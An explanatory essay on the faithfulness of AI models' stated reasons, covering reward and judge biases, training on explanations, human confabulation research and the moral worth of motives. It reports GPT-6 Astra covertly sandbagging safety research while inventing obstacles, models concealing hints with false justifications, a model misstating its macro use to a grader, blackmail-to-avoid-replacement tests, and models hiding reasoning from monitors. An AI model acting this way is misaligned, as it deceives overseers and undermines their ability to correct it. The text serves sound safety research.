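When wrong answers came with explanations, open-source judges' rejection rates fell by about 20 points, and those of four of the six proprietary judges fell by between 4 and 13 points. The other two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more of the wrong answers that came with explanations, although Luna became more lenient on a second set of images. Telling judges to be conservative helped on average, but unevenly, raising one model's rejection rate for wrong answers by 22.7 points and slightly lowering another's.

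These judges assessed whether answers were correct, not whether a model deserved moral credit, and the explanations supported an answer rather than stating a motive. Human raters also reacted somewhat differently in Palta and colleagues' study, where supporting rationales lowered their ratings of right answers. So the experiment cannot show that a judge would reward a chatbot for saying it cares about honesty. But the judges were given the image and could have checked each explanation against it, whereas a claim about a motive gives a judge much less to check.

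### Models in place of human observers

Some researchers use language models to simulate the people in psychology experiments, which is cheaper than recruiting participants. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) tested whether simulated observers see the same motives as real ones. In their scenario, a physician, Dr Bauer, learns that a colleague has billed a health insurer for treatments that never took place. Bauer either keeps quiet or reports the fraud to the hospital's compliance department, the authorities or a national newspaper.

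The human ratings came from two samples in an earlier study, with 125 and 742 people. Each person read one version and rated Bauer's possible motives and character from 1 to 6. Wu and Dreher asked five models the same questions and told them to answer as a member of the public of a certain age and gender. The table compares the models with the smaller human sample. Each figure is the average rating when Bauer reported the fraud minus the average when Bauer kept quiet.

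| | Good character | Wish to do what is right | Desire to help | Desire to harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | +2.55 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +3.62 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | +2.21 | +4.95 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.93 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People and models both rated Bauer more favorably for reporting the fraud and ranked the four choices in broadly the same order, but their ratings of Bauer's motives differed. People thought the whistleblower had a stronger sense of duty and slightly more malice than the silent physician, but no stronger desire to help. All five models rated the whistleblower's desire to help higher than the silent physician's, by 0.65 to 3.52 points.

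The human ratings also qualify Kraft-Todd and colleagues' finding that observers group the motive to do what is right with the motive to benefit others. People who see one motive in an agent may tend to see the other, but an act can still raise the average rating of only one.

People were much more suspicious when Bauer went to the newspaper than when Bauer told the compliance department. They rated Bauer's desire to harm higher (3.68 against 1.98) and Bauer's character lower (3.38 against 4.34). GPT-4o's ratings differed in the same directions but by less, at 1.76 against 1.28 for desire to harm and 4.51 against 4.96 for character. A newspaper story can do more damage than an internal report, so this isn't a clean test of virtue discounting. Still, a researcher who relied on GPT-4o to study suspicion of public good deeds could easily underestimate it.

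Models may therefore be useful for predicting which act people will approve of most, but much less useful for finding out what motives people see in it. If simulated participants took part in the proposed chatbot experiment, they might rank the replies correctly but believe too readily in the chatbot's good intentions. Querying the same model more often would not fix this, because the extra answers would have the same bias.

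The study used one scenario and five models. Some of the models were fairly old, and newer ones might answer more like people. The models were also playing the part of ordinary people, and might infer different motives when asked to judge responses. Bauer never states a motive, so the study didn't directly test how models react to a stated motive.

### A bonus for the right words

A small preference for principled language can make training favour a worse action. Suppose a judge scores a chatbot's action out of 10 and adds 1.5 points if the chatbot gives a principled reason. A user asks for an honest restaurant review. One response leaves out a true complaint about the food and explains that kindness matters. The other includes the complaint and gives no reason. The first response gets the higher total if the judge scores its action less than 1.5 points below the other's.

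| Response | Quality of action | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the complaint, cites kindness | 6 | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Includes the complaint, gives no reason | 7 | 0 | 7 |

The worse response scores higher because the bonus is larger than the difference in quality. The narrow margin may have little effect on how strongly training favours that response. Group relative policy optimisation, one of the training methods that Pan and colleagues describe, compares responses to the same request by subtracting the group's average score from each score and dividing by the standard deviation. For these two responses the average is 7.25 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so the worse response gets +1 and the better one gets −1. Without the bonus, the average would be 6.5 and the standard deviation 0.5, and training would favour the better response just as strongly, with +1 for the better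 response and −1 for the worse one.

A third response might include the complaint and say that readers deserve honesty. It would score 8.5, higher than either of the others. If the model produces such responses often enough during training, the worse action loses its advantage, but the model also learns to give a principled reason for everything. The bonus does more lasting harm when the worse action is easier to defend in principled language, as a needless refusal may be. In all of these cases, the model's actual reason does not affect the score.

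The numbers are invented, but explanations can change real scores by similar amounts. In Cai and colleagues' main test, explanations raised the average rating of wrong answers by about 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, equivalent to 1.4 points out of 10. The increase was 0.20 to 0.23 when the answer and explanation were a single open-ended response, as they often are in a chatbot's reply. A statement about motives might have a smaller effect than an argument that the answer is right.

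Pan and colleagues use the term "faithfulness bias" for a reward model's preference for plausible explanations over faithful ones. They point out that faithfulness differs from correctness, since a model can reach the right answer but invent its account of how it got there, or faithfully report reasoning that is wrong. A reward model given only the text cannot tell genuine reasoning from a rationalisation. The review describes research by Ferreira and colleagues in which reward models gave high scores to plausible but unfaithful explanations. Supplying information about the model's internal workings helped expose the mismatch.

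Developers can avoid rewarding persuasive rationalisations by scoring only the final answer, but according to the review, this doesn't make explanations reliably faithful either. In one study it describes, models learned to exploit a misleading cue more often without becoming more likely to mention it. Pan and colleagues argue that better scoring can in principle correct other biases, such as a preference for long answers, but that a judge needs evidence from beyond the text to correct a preference for persuasive rationalisations.

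### Demonstrating reasons instead of rewarding them

Developers can also train a model to imitate examples in which an assistant acts well and explains why. In these examples, the explanation accompanies an action the developers want, whereas the bonus in the toy score goes to any action with a principled explanation.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried this at Anthropic, which develops Claude. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often it misbehaved after training on different examples.

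| Training examples | Rate of misconduct |
|---|---|
| No extra examples | 22% |
| Assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Assistant behaves well and discusses its ethics and values | About 3% |

The first set of examples contained about 10,000 transcripts of dilemmas very similar to those in the test. To produce examples with more ethical deliberation, the researchers gave the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to oppose deception and be open about its reasoning, then removed these instructions before training. The reasoning in the examples was the explanation the assistant gave the user, so the assistant demonstrated stated reasons.

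The results were similar when the researchers gave each version the same number of transcripts, so the number of transcripts doesn't explain the difference. But the additional instructions could also have changed the assistant's tone or how it handled the dilemma, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adding a reason to the same act.

Kutasov and colleagues also selected examples using scores from the reward model they used in ordinary training. This worked even worse than choosing examples in which the assistant behaved well. They think the reward model's scores were a poor guide to how an AI should behave in such situations.

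The most efficient examples were conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice. Training on 3 million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as training on about 85 million tokens of dilemmas resembling the test. Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out the character and values it wants Claude to have. This step was especially important, and without it the misconduct rate was 19%. Training on demonstrated reasons therefore still relies on an automated judge, because an AI model decided which reasons looked good enough to teach.

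Developers can also explain the principles before they show examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models first on documents discussing a Model Spec, which describes how a model should behave and why, and then on example conversations. In one experiment, two copies of a small Llama model were trained on identical examples of cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. The first copy then preferred affordable art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

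Li and colleagues then used documents about self-preservation and the danger of believing that ends justify means. In tests where a model could harm people to avoid being replaced, the documents and examples together reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Without the documents, examples with written reasoning reduced the rates to 48% and 14%.

Explaining the values behind a set of rules improved models' behaviour, but so did adding more detailed rules. Explanations were better at preventing one failure, in which models reinterpreted their safety rules to justify harm. In one of the two models, this happened 20% of the time with the basic rules, 12% with more detailed rules and 2% with explanations.

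### Whether the taught reasons became operative

Better behaviour does not show that a model now acts for the reasons it learned to state. It may have learned how a well-behaved assistant acts and, separately, what one says. The cheese experiment is stronger evidence than a fall in misconduct, because the two copies learned from the same examples and differed only in the explanation they were given. But documents praising American things could make a model more pro-American without affecting what it learned from the cheese examples.

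*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility in an approximate replication with six models. If the documents change what a model learns from the examples, the two together should have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, an interaction like the one in the shopkeeper table. The study made 12 comparisons, one for each value in each model. Six showed a clear interaction, one showed a marginal interaction and five showed none.

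Their main experiment tested whether a model assigning crews to trading voyages in an invented world would follow a charter of fair rules or choose the cheapest crew. The researchers first trained it on documents about AI dispatchers that follow the charter. They then gave it 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so the examples were consistent with either motive. In test cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

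They then repeated the training but replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time. But in conversation, the two versions discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often. An observer who asked them about their principles would have had no reason to trust one more than the other.

The second version also followed the charter less often as the charter's choice became more expensive, while the first version barely changed. In a related test, another model sometimes quoted the charter in its written reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

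Taught principles can still affect behaviour. The charter documents had a large effect when no later example contradicted them, and principles sometimes gave partial protection when examples did. Baines and colleagues repeated Li and colleagues' misconduct test with 2% of the examples altered to oppose the principles. Misconduct was 31% in a model that had read the explanatory documents and 65% in one that had not. With no altered examples, the model that had read the documents misbehaved 6% of the time. The evidence is also limited, since the trading world was artificial, most conditions involved a single training run, and AI companies may have better methods.

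How well the effect survives further training is also uncertain. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution persisted through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores. But according to Baines and colleagues, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that such effects tended to disappear when models were further trained in reasoning.

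Good behaviour in new situations can have causes other than a model having absorbed the principles. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, found that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits also improved behaviour well beyond the areas covered in training. Kutasov and colleagues found another reason for caution. Even after training on the constitution, their models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and when asked "what do you think".

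## Whether the stated reason produced the behaviour

People also misreport why they act. Psychologists discovered this by controlling what caused people's choices and then asking them to explain why they chose as they did. Researchers now test AI models in much the same way.

### How people explain their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers suggested it, nearly all denied that it had affected them. In another experiment, memorising word pairs such as "ocean–moon" roughly doubled how often students named Tide as a detergent, but the students explained their answer by saying that Tide was well known or that they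 liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often cannot directly observe the process behind their choices, so they infer a likely cause from common ideas about what influences people. Participants' accounts of what had influenced them often matched the guesses of outsiders who had only read about the situation. If they are right, a shopkeeper explaining his own honesty may be inferring a motive much as his customers do.

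In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials, they used sleight of hand to give participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the switch at the time in only 13% of these trials, or about 26% when counting those who later said they had suspected something. Many fluently defended a choice they had not made. One said "I like earrings", although the face that person had chosen had none. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

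People can also defend moral opinions they did not express. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had 160 people fill in a survey of moral principles, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements they had answered. When participants went back over their answers, 69% accepted at least one of the reversed statements, and many argued for the opposite of their original view.

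Critics dispute how much these experiments show. Smith and Miller (1978) pointed out that each shopper saw only one arrangement of stockings, while the effect of position appears only when many shoppers are compared. A shopper could therefore miss the effect and still know their own reason for choosing. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, added that position may have worked indirectly. Shoppers who examined the stockings from left to right may have come to think that the last pair was better, in which case "it looked better made" accurately described their immediate reason.

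Choice blindness experiments have a similar weakness. Someone handed the photograph they rejected can honestly describe what they like about the face, so they may be mistaken about which face they chose rather than why they chose it. Better questioning also helps people notice the switch. Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment but had a trained interviewer first guide some participants through how they had made the choice. These participants noticed the switch 80% of the time.

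The experiments show that people can give a sincere, detailed reason for a choice that something else produced, and that listeners would have trouble telling. Ericsson and Simon (1980) had already argued that people report what is on their minds during a task more accurately than why they did something earlier. So the experiments don't show that people are usually wrong about their reasons, especially when they have thought carefully about a decision.

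### Lies, self-deception and honest mistakes

A shopkeeper who claims to act on principle but really acts for trade is lying if he knows the real reason. He has deceived himself if he has plenty of evidence of it but avoids thinking about it because he prefers to see himself as a man of principle. He is honestly mistaken if he has drawn a reasonable conclusion from poor evidence, as the shoppers did. They had nothing to gain by attributing their choice to the stockings themselves rather than to where they were placed.

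What would change a shopkeeper's false account of his motive depends on whether he is lying, self-deceived or honestly mistaken. A liar might tell the truth in an anonymous survey, but the other two would repeat their answers. A self-deceived shopkeeper might admit to thinking about trade if he came to believe this was nothing to be ashamed of. An honestly mistaken one would need new evidence, such as a record showing that he gives correct change to regulars but shortchanges tourists.

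All three explanations are equally unfaithful, so a test of faithfulness does not distinguish between these kinds of error. Calling a model's explanation a lie would also require evidence that the model had represented the real cause when it named a different one.

### A counterfactual test

Researchers can test an explanation by changing the suspected cause while holding everything else fixed, then checking whether the behaviour changes and whether the explanation includes that cause. A faithful explanation includes the cause if and only if the behaviour depended on it.

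Suppose a chatbot answers 100 multiple-choice questions. A researcher then asks each question again, adding a note that a professor prefers a particular answer, always different from the chatbot's first answer. The chatbot switches to the professor's answer on 40 questions. In 10 of those 40 cases, it admits in its explanation that the professor's opinion influenced it. The disclosure rate is 10 ÷ 40, or 25%. The other 60 answers are excluded because the note did not change them, so the chatbot had no influence to admit.

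Chatbots' answers vary from one run to the next, so the researcher should also repeat the questions without the note. If 5 answers switch to the professor's choice anyway, the note probably changed only about 35, and the disclosure rate could be as high as 10 ÷ 35, or 29%. The researcher should also read the explanations for the 60 unchanged answers. If the chatbot credits the professor in 15 of those, it mentions him 25% of the time whether or not the answer changed, and its admissions are no evidence that the note changed an answer.

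Removing a reason to see whether the behaviour changes can miss a cause when the agent has two sufficient reasons. If a shopkeeper would give correct change either on principle or to keep customers, removing either reason alone changes nothing, so each seems irrelevant. The researcher has to test each reason with the other absent. For example, watching how the shopkeeper treats a tourist who will never return and could not tell anyone tests whether principle alone is enough.

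In April 2025, Anthropic ran an experiment much like the one with the professor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for these answers instead of mentioning the hints.

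A model that doesn't mention a hint may still be giving its real reasoning. Exame also describes work by Zaman and Srivastava, who showed that a hint can shape the steps of an argument without appearing in it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed for not mentioning the hint counted as faithful by other measures. The professor's note might lead a chatbot to consider his answer first and find a good argument for it, and that argument might then determine the chatbot's answer. An explanation that gave only the argument would be true but incomplete. Newell and Shanks defend the shoppers on much the same grounds.

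### Reasons planted by researchers

Researchers can also write the reason themselves, so that they know what it was. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, did this with three models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers asked for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and picked 50 requests for which the answers almost always included the same item, such as Albert Einstein for the scientists.

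They then inserted an instruction in the model's reasoning to leave that item out, with either a hateful reason (Einstein was human and the model hated humans) or a respectable one (pseudoscientific groups had co-opted his name). They then asked the model why it had not mentioned Einstein. An automated judge counted an answer as an admission only if it gave the planted reason and presented it as the model's own. The table shows percentages of responses.

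| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item listed, nothing planted | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Item listed, hateful reason planted | 26.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Item listed, respectable reason planted | 43.6 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Hateful reason admitted | 5.1 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| Respectable reason admitted | 35.3 | 70.9 | 14.2 |

The planted text clearly changed the lists, so written reasoning can affect what a model does. But the models rarely disclosed the hateful reason and instead gave harmless explanations, such as covering a range of scientific fields. Qwen3-235B usually disclosed the respectable reason, so it omitted the hateful one selectively.

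Some of the admission rates are probably too low because they cover all responses, including those that still listed Einstein and so had no omission to explain. When the planted reason was respectable, DeepSeek-R1 omitted Einstein in 56.4% of responses. If all its admissions came from those responses, its admission rate among them was up to 63%. The same correction leaves every rate for the hateful reason below 20%.

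A bigger problem is that the planted reason may not have caused the behaviour. The inserted text combined an instruction (leave out Einstein) with a reason for following it. Qwen3-235B complied almost equally often whether the reason was hateful or respectable, which suggests that the instruction accounted for most of the compliance. If so, an explanation that omitted the hatred left out something that had little effect on the behaviour, although its claim about covering different fields was still false. Planting the instruction without a reason would help to separate their effects.

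The respectable reasons are also easier to guess. A model explaining why Coca-Cola was left off a list of famous drinks companies could easily generate the planted reason, that sugar is unhealthy. Some apparent admissions may therefore be lucky guesses of the kind Nisbett and Wilson described.

### Before and after a decision

If people report their thoughts best during a task, models' reasons might also be more informative when given before a decision. In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) compared the reasons models gave when told to reason before deciding with those they gave when told to decide first. They used 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes could save only one of two groups.

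An automated judge sorted the models' reasons into those about outcomes, such as saving more lives, and those about duties or fairness, such as protecting the vulnerable. Outcomes made up about 53% of the reasons models gave before deciding and about 62% of those they gave afterwards, so duties and fairness made up a larger share when models reasoned first. The order also affected their choices. When the groups differed in size, models saved the larger one about 79% of the time if they reasoned first and 64% if they decided first.

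Models that often cited the number of lives tended to save the larger group. Such correlations between reasons and choices were also generally stronger when models gave their reasons before deciding. Samway and colleagues suggest that explanations given afterwards may serve to meet an expectation that the model will explain itself, and may not reflect how it decided.

The researchers acknowledge that their results do not establish that the stated reasons caused the choices. The change in choices is good evidence that reasoning before choosing makes a difference, because the researchers controlled the order. The correlations are weaker evidence because they compare whole models. One model might talk about saving lives more than another, and also save more lives, even if its stated reasons did not cause any particular choice. Reasons written after a decision cannot have caused it, but they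 could still accurately describe what did.

### Judges that explain their verdicts

Automated judges often justify their scores, but the reasons they give may not be what produced the scores. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested five small open models that compared two summaries of a document and explained which was better. In most tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither had a real advantage. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by older software. They then hid the labels, swapped them or replaced them with an uninformative badge.

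In one test, judges saw swapped labels, gave a verdict and then learned the supposedly correct labels. They changed their verdicts 76% to 85% of the time, although the summaries stayed the same. Some of these changes may be a reaction to being corrected, since a judge may take a correction as a request to reconsider.

The explanations changed too, even when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues report differences of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, but these figures are hard to interpret. Two unrelated texts would score about 0.5 under the formula they give, so the figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably. Their measure of whether explanations leaned towards the label is also hard to interpret, because the highest score for any judge was about 0.43, below the 0.5 that tossing a coin would give. They did not count how often judges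 disclosed that a label had influenced them.

There is stronger evidence that labels changed the verdicts and that a different procedure can reduce the effect. The researchers had judges write notes on each summary, with supporting quotations, before giving any scores. The judges could not edit the notes afterwards and had to base their scores on them. Under this procedure, the judges reversed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts when they learned the correct labels. Telling judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency made almost no difference, but the prompt for that version had them give the verdict before the explanation.

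Judges that wrote notes first also called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie without labels, while judges without special instructions almost never did. A tie is the right answer for equivalent summaries, but a judge that starts with a tie may also be less likely to change its verdict. The study gives no confidence intervals. It covers only summaries, so larger judges scoring moral explanations might behave differently.

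### An invented obstacle

Unfaithful explanations do not always make an agent look more principled. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra was doing worse work on some AI safety research while blaming technical obstacles. According to IT之家's Chinese news report on the study, *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, staff first noticed the problem in August. Astra was adding unnecessary preconditions, abandoning solutions that worked and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One project on sabotage by AI models stalled for days, then moved quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

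OpenAI tested this with pairs of coding tasks in which the code did the same thing, but the names, comments and documentation presented the work as either safety research or research into making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no difference. Because only the presentation changed, this is good evidence that the presentation affected the quality of Astra's work, and that Astra's talk of technical obstacles concealed this effect.

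To find out why, OpenAI removed different kinds of runs and measured the gap again.

| Runs included | Gap in items completed |
|---|---|
| All | 6 points |
| Without open refusals | 5 points |
| Also without stated decisions to withhold help | 4.7 points |
| Also without any ethical doubt in the reasoning | 0.75 points |

About two-thirds of the gap disappeared only at the last step. Astra therefore tended to do worse work when it had ethical doubts, even when it neither refused nor wrote that it would hold back. In one case, it withheld a code fix without saying so because it believed the fix would help an experiment that trained a model to evade monitoring.

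Removing runs does not isolate the effect of Astra's doubts, however, because it may have had them mainly about tasks that it would have done badly for another reason. A direct intervention offers some support for the ethical explanation. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the gap grew by 50% when the developers' instructions told Astra to be careful. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation. It found no evidence in the written reasoning that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, but could not rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

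Astra's technical excuse may therefore have hidden a principled motive, as the manager's talk of staff turnover hid her concern for fairness. But Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, suggested that safety tasks resemble requests that models learn to refuse, though not closely enough to trigger an open refusal. If so, Astra's doubt about ethics was closer to a trained aversion than to a considered objection.

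Training may also have encouraged the concealment. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, and IT之家 reports that one automated grader tended to give higher scores for secretly withholding help than for openly refusing or helping fully. OpenAI could not establish whether this grader caused the behaviour.

### Evidence from inside the model

A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, can contain information that it never writes down. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed a method for describing activations in readable text (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information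 about the activation. The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals.

The method gives some help in telling lies from mistakes. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a problem whose answer was 491, using a calculator tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on an answer it had already worked out. They referred to deception only at the point where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers think it noticed the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive. A separate technique for tracing influences inside the model also showed it relying on its own earlier answer.

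Another case looks more like deliberate deception. Claude Mythos Preview had to complete a task without macros (shortcuts that run a series of commands). It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it had not. Descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a grader, but its written reasoning never mentioned doing so.

The researchers also applied the counterfactual test directly to activations. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of one activation, rebuilt an activation from each version, and used the difference between the two to adjust the model's internal state. After this, the model gave odd numbers much more often. The request had not changed,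 so this is evidence that the unstated reward was one of the reasons it had chosen even numbers. However, the effect was fragile and did not appear with the publicly available version of the model.

In another test, Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. In one transcript it chose not to, and its reasoning did not mention that this might be a test. However, the description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it has no such suspicion. But the description shows at most that the suspicion was present, not that it affected the decision.

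The descriptions also often contain false details about the text the model has just read, although their general themes are more reliable, especially themes that recur across several neighbouring words. The researchers could check these details against the text, but not claims about what the model was thinking. The model that writes the descriptions might also add its own inferences, in which case the description would be another plausible explanation that needed testing.

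A description may also miss what the model openly says. In the blackmail tests, the method detected suspicion less often than the model expressed it in writing, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. Describing every activation would take a lot of computation, because each description is about 500 tokens long. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the descriptions to form hypotheses and testing those by other means.

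Hao and colleagues also looked at activations, but their evidence is weaker. When Qwen3-8B explained why it had left out Einstein and other expected items, its activations correlated with patterns associated with flattery (up to 0.56) and dishonesty (up to 0.41). These are the highest values across 50 items in one small model. The analysis also doesn't compare false explanations with honest ones, so the patterns may reflect how the model answers an awkward question, truthfully or not.

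### How visible reasoning is changing

Most tests of faithfulness rely on what models write before they answer. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) concludes that this kind of evidence is becoming less dependable. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

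Models can now do more reasoning without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models the institute had tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A short explanation may once have indicated that a model had done little reasoning, but that inference is now much less safe.

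Models have also become better at controlling what their reasoning reveals. Recent models were better at omitting particular content when the institute told them to, though they still struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, for reasoning of around 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed instructions to alter its reasoning in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%.

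These tests measure only what models can do when asked. OpenAI says its evidence of Astra evading monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to do so, and that it has seen no sign of Astra hiding a second meaning in ordinary-looking text. Even so, researchers can now infer less from a missing reason than they used to, because a model may not have needed to write it down or may have been able to leave it out.

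Reading more of a model's reasoning can make a monitor less accurate. Exame describes a simulated security test in which the UK institute used GPT-6.2 Astra to check records of GPT-6 Astra breaking rules. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. It may have accepted plausible justifications, as other automated judges do. But the two models are closely related and may share blind spots. OpenAI has not said how many records the comparison included or why the monitor did worse.

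## Whether stated reasons should earn moral credit

Observers often give an agent credit for a stated principle, although something else may have moved the agent. Experiments can measure this credit but cannot settle whether the agent deserves it. A short argument from moral philosophy implies that a statement alone does not earn it:

1. The credit an agent deserves for an act depends on the reason that moved the agent to do it.
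2. A statement of a principle is not the reason that moved the agent.
3. So a statement of a principle does not, by itself, earn credit for the act.

On this argument, a shopkeeper who gives correct change because he thinks cheating is wrong, and says so, still deserves credit. He deserves it for acting on the principle, and would deserve just as much if he had said nothing. If the earlier table of shopkeepers showed deserved credit instead of ratings, the values would differ only between columns.

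The conclusion follows only if credit does not also depend on announcing the reason. It may well depend on other things. In *Corporate Moral Credit*, Rozeboom suggests that a restaurant may deserve less credit for donating leftovers if throwing them away would have cost just as much. The first premise should therefore allow for the act's difficulty as well as its reason. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to explain why announcing a motive should count too.

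The second premise is hard to deny, but sometimes speaking is itself the good deed. A politician who defends an unpopular minority in a speech may deserve credit for speaking. The first premise then applies to the speech, so her credit depends on whether she gave it out of concern for the minority or to win votes.

### Why the reason matters

In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly (2002) defines the moral worth of an act as the extent to which the agent deserves praise or blame for it. Two people might give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other only because her accountant advised it. The gifts are equally desirable, but the donors do not deserve the same praise.

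One explanation is that self-interest is unreliable, so a shopkeeper who is honest for profit will cheat when cheating pays. Arpaly argues that this is not the whole explanation, because even if an invisible hand made the profit motive always produce right actions, the profit-seeking shopkeeper would still seem to do the right thing by accident. Arpaly compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel, though the scandal has nothing to do with what makes the book good.

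The premise does not depend on Kant's moral theory. In *Utilitarianism*, Mill judges acts by their consequences, so someone who saves a drowning person does the right thing whether he acts from duty or hopes for a reward. But Mill also holds that motive matters a great deal to the agent's worth. A utilitarian can therefore approve of both Oxfam donations and still think better of the compassionate donor.

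Mill's critic J. Llewellyn Davies objected that motives can also affect whether an act is right. He imagined a tyrant who saves an enemy from drowning in order to torture him, and asked whether anyone would call the rescue right. Mill replied that the tyrant differs from an ordinary rescuer in what he intends to do as well as in his motive, because the rescue is the first step of a worse act. Similarly, a shopkeeper who gives correct change to win a customer's confidence before swindling her is doing something different from an honest shopkeeper who gives correct change.

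In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Markovits (2010) argues that a right action has moral worth only if the person performs it for the right reasons. Markovits finds that combining this view with utilitarianism has implausible implications, and counts that against utilitarianism.

### Which reasons earn credit

Philosophers who agree that the agent's reason matters disagree about which reasons earn credit. In *Trying to Act Rightly*, Johnson King compares two fictional characters called Finn. One, a soldier in a *Star Wars* film, frees a prisoner and, when asked why, says "Because it's the right thing to do". The other, Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, helps Jim escape from slavery although he believes that this is stealing and therefore wrong.

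Arpaly and Markovits think Huck deserves credit because he responds to what makes his act right. On Arpaly's reading, Huck has come to see Jim as a full person by spending time with him, even though he never draws the moral conclusion. Arpaly also argues that wanting to do right is not enough to earn credit. She imagines Ron, an extremist who sees nothing wrong with killing in general but thinks it wrong to kill a fellow Jew. Ron would like to kill Tamara, but he spares her because she is Jewish and he wants to do the right thing. His act is right, but his reason for it has no moral importance.

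Johnson King replies that Huck does the right thing by accident because he has no idea that it is right. One of her comparisons is to a dancer whose improvised movements happen to spell out Gray's *Elegy* in semaphore, a language she does not know. The dancer chose every movement, and those movements make the dance a rendition of the poem, but she still performed the poem by accident. Coates (2021) defends the opposing view in *Moral Worth and Accidentally Right Actions*, arguing that an act done for the reasons that make it right no longer looks accidental once conditional reasons are taken into account.

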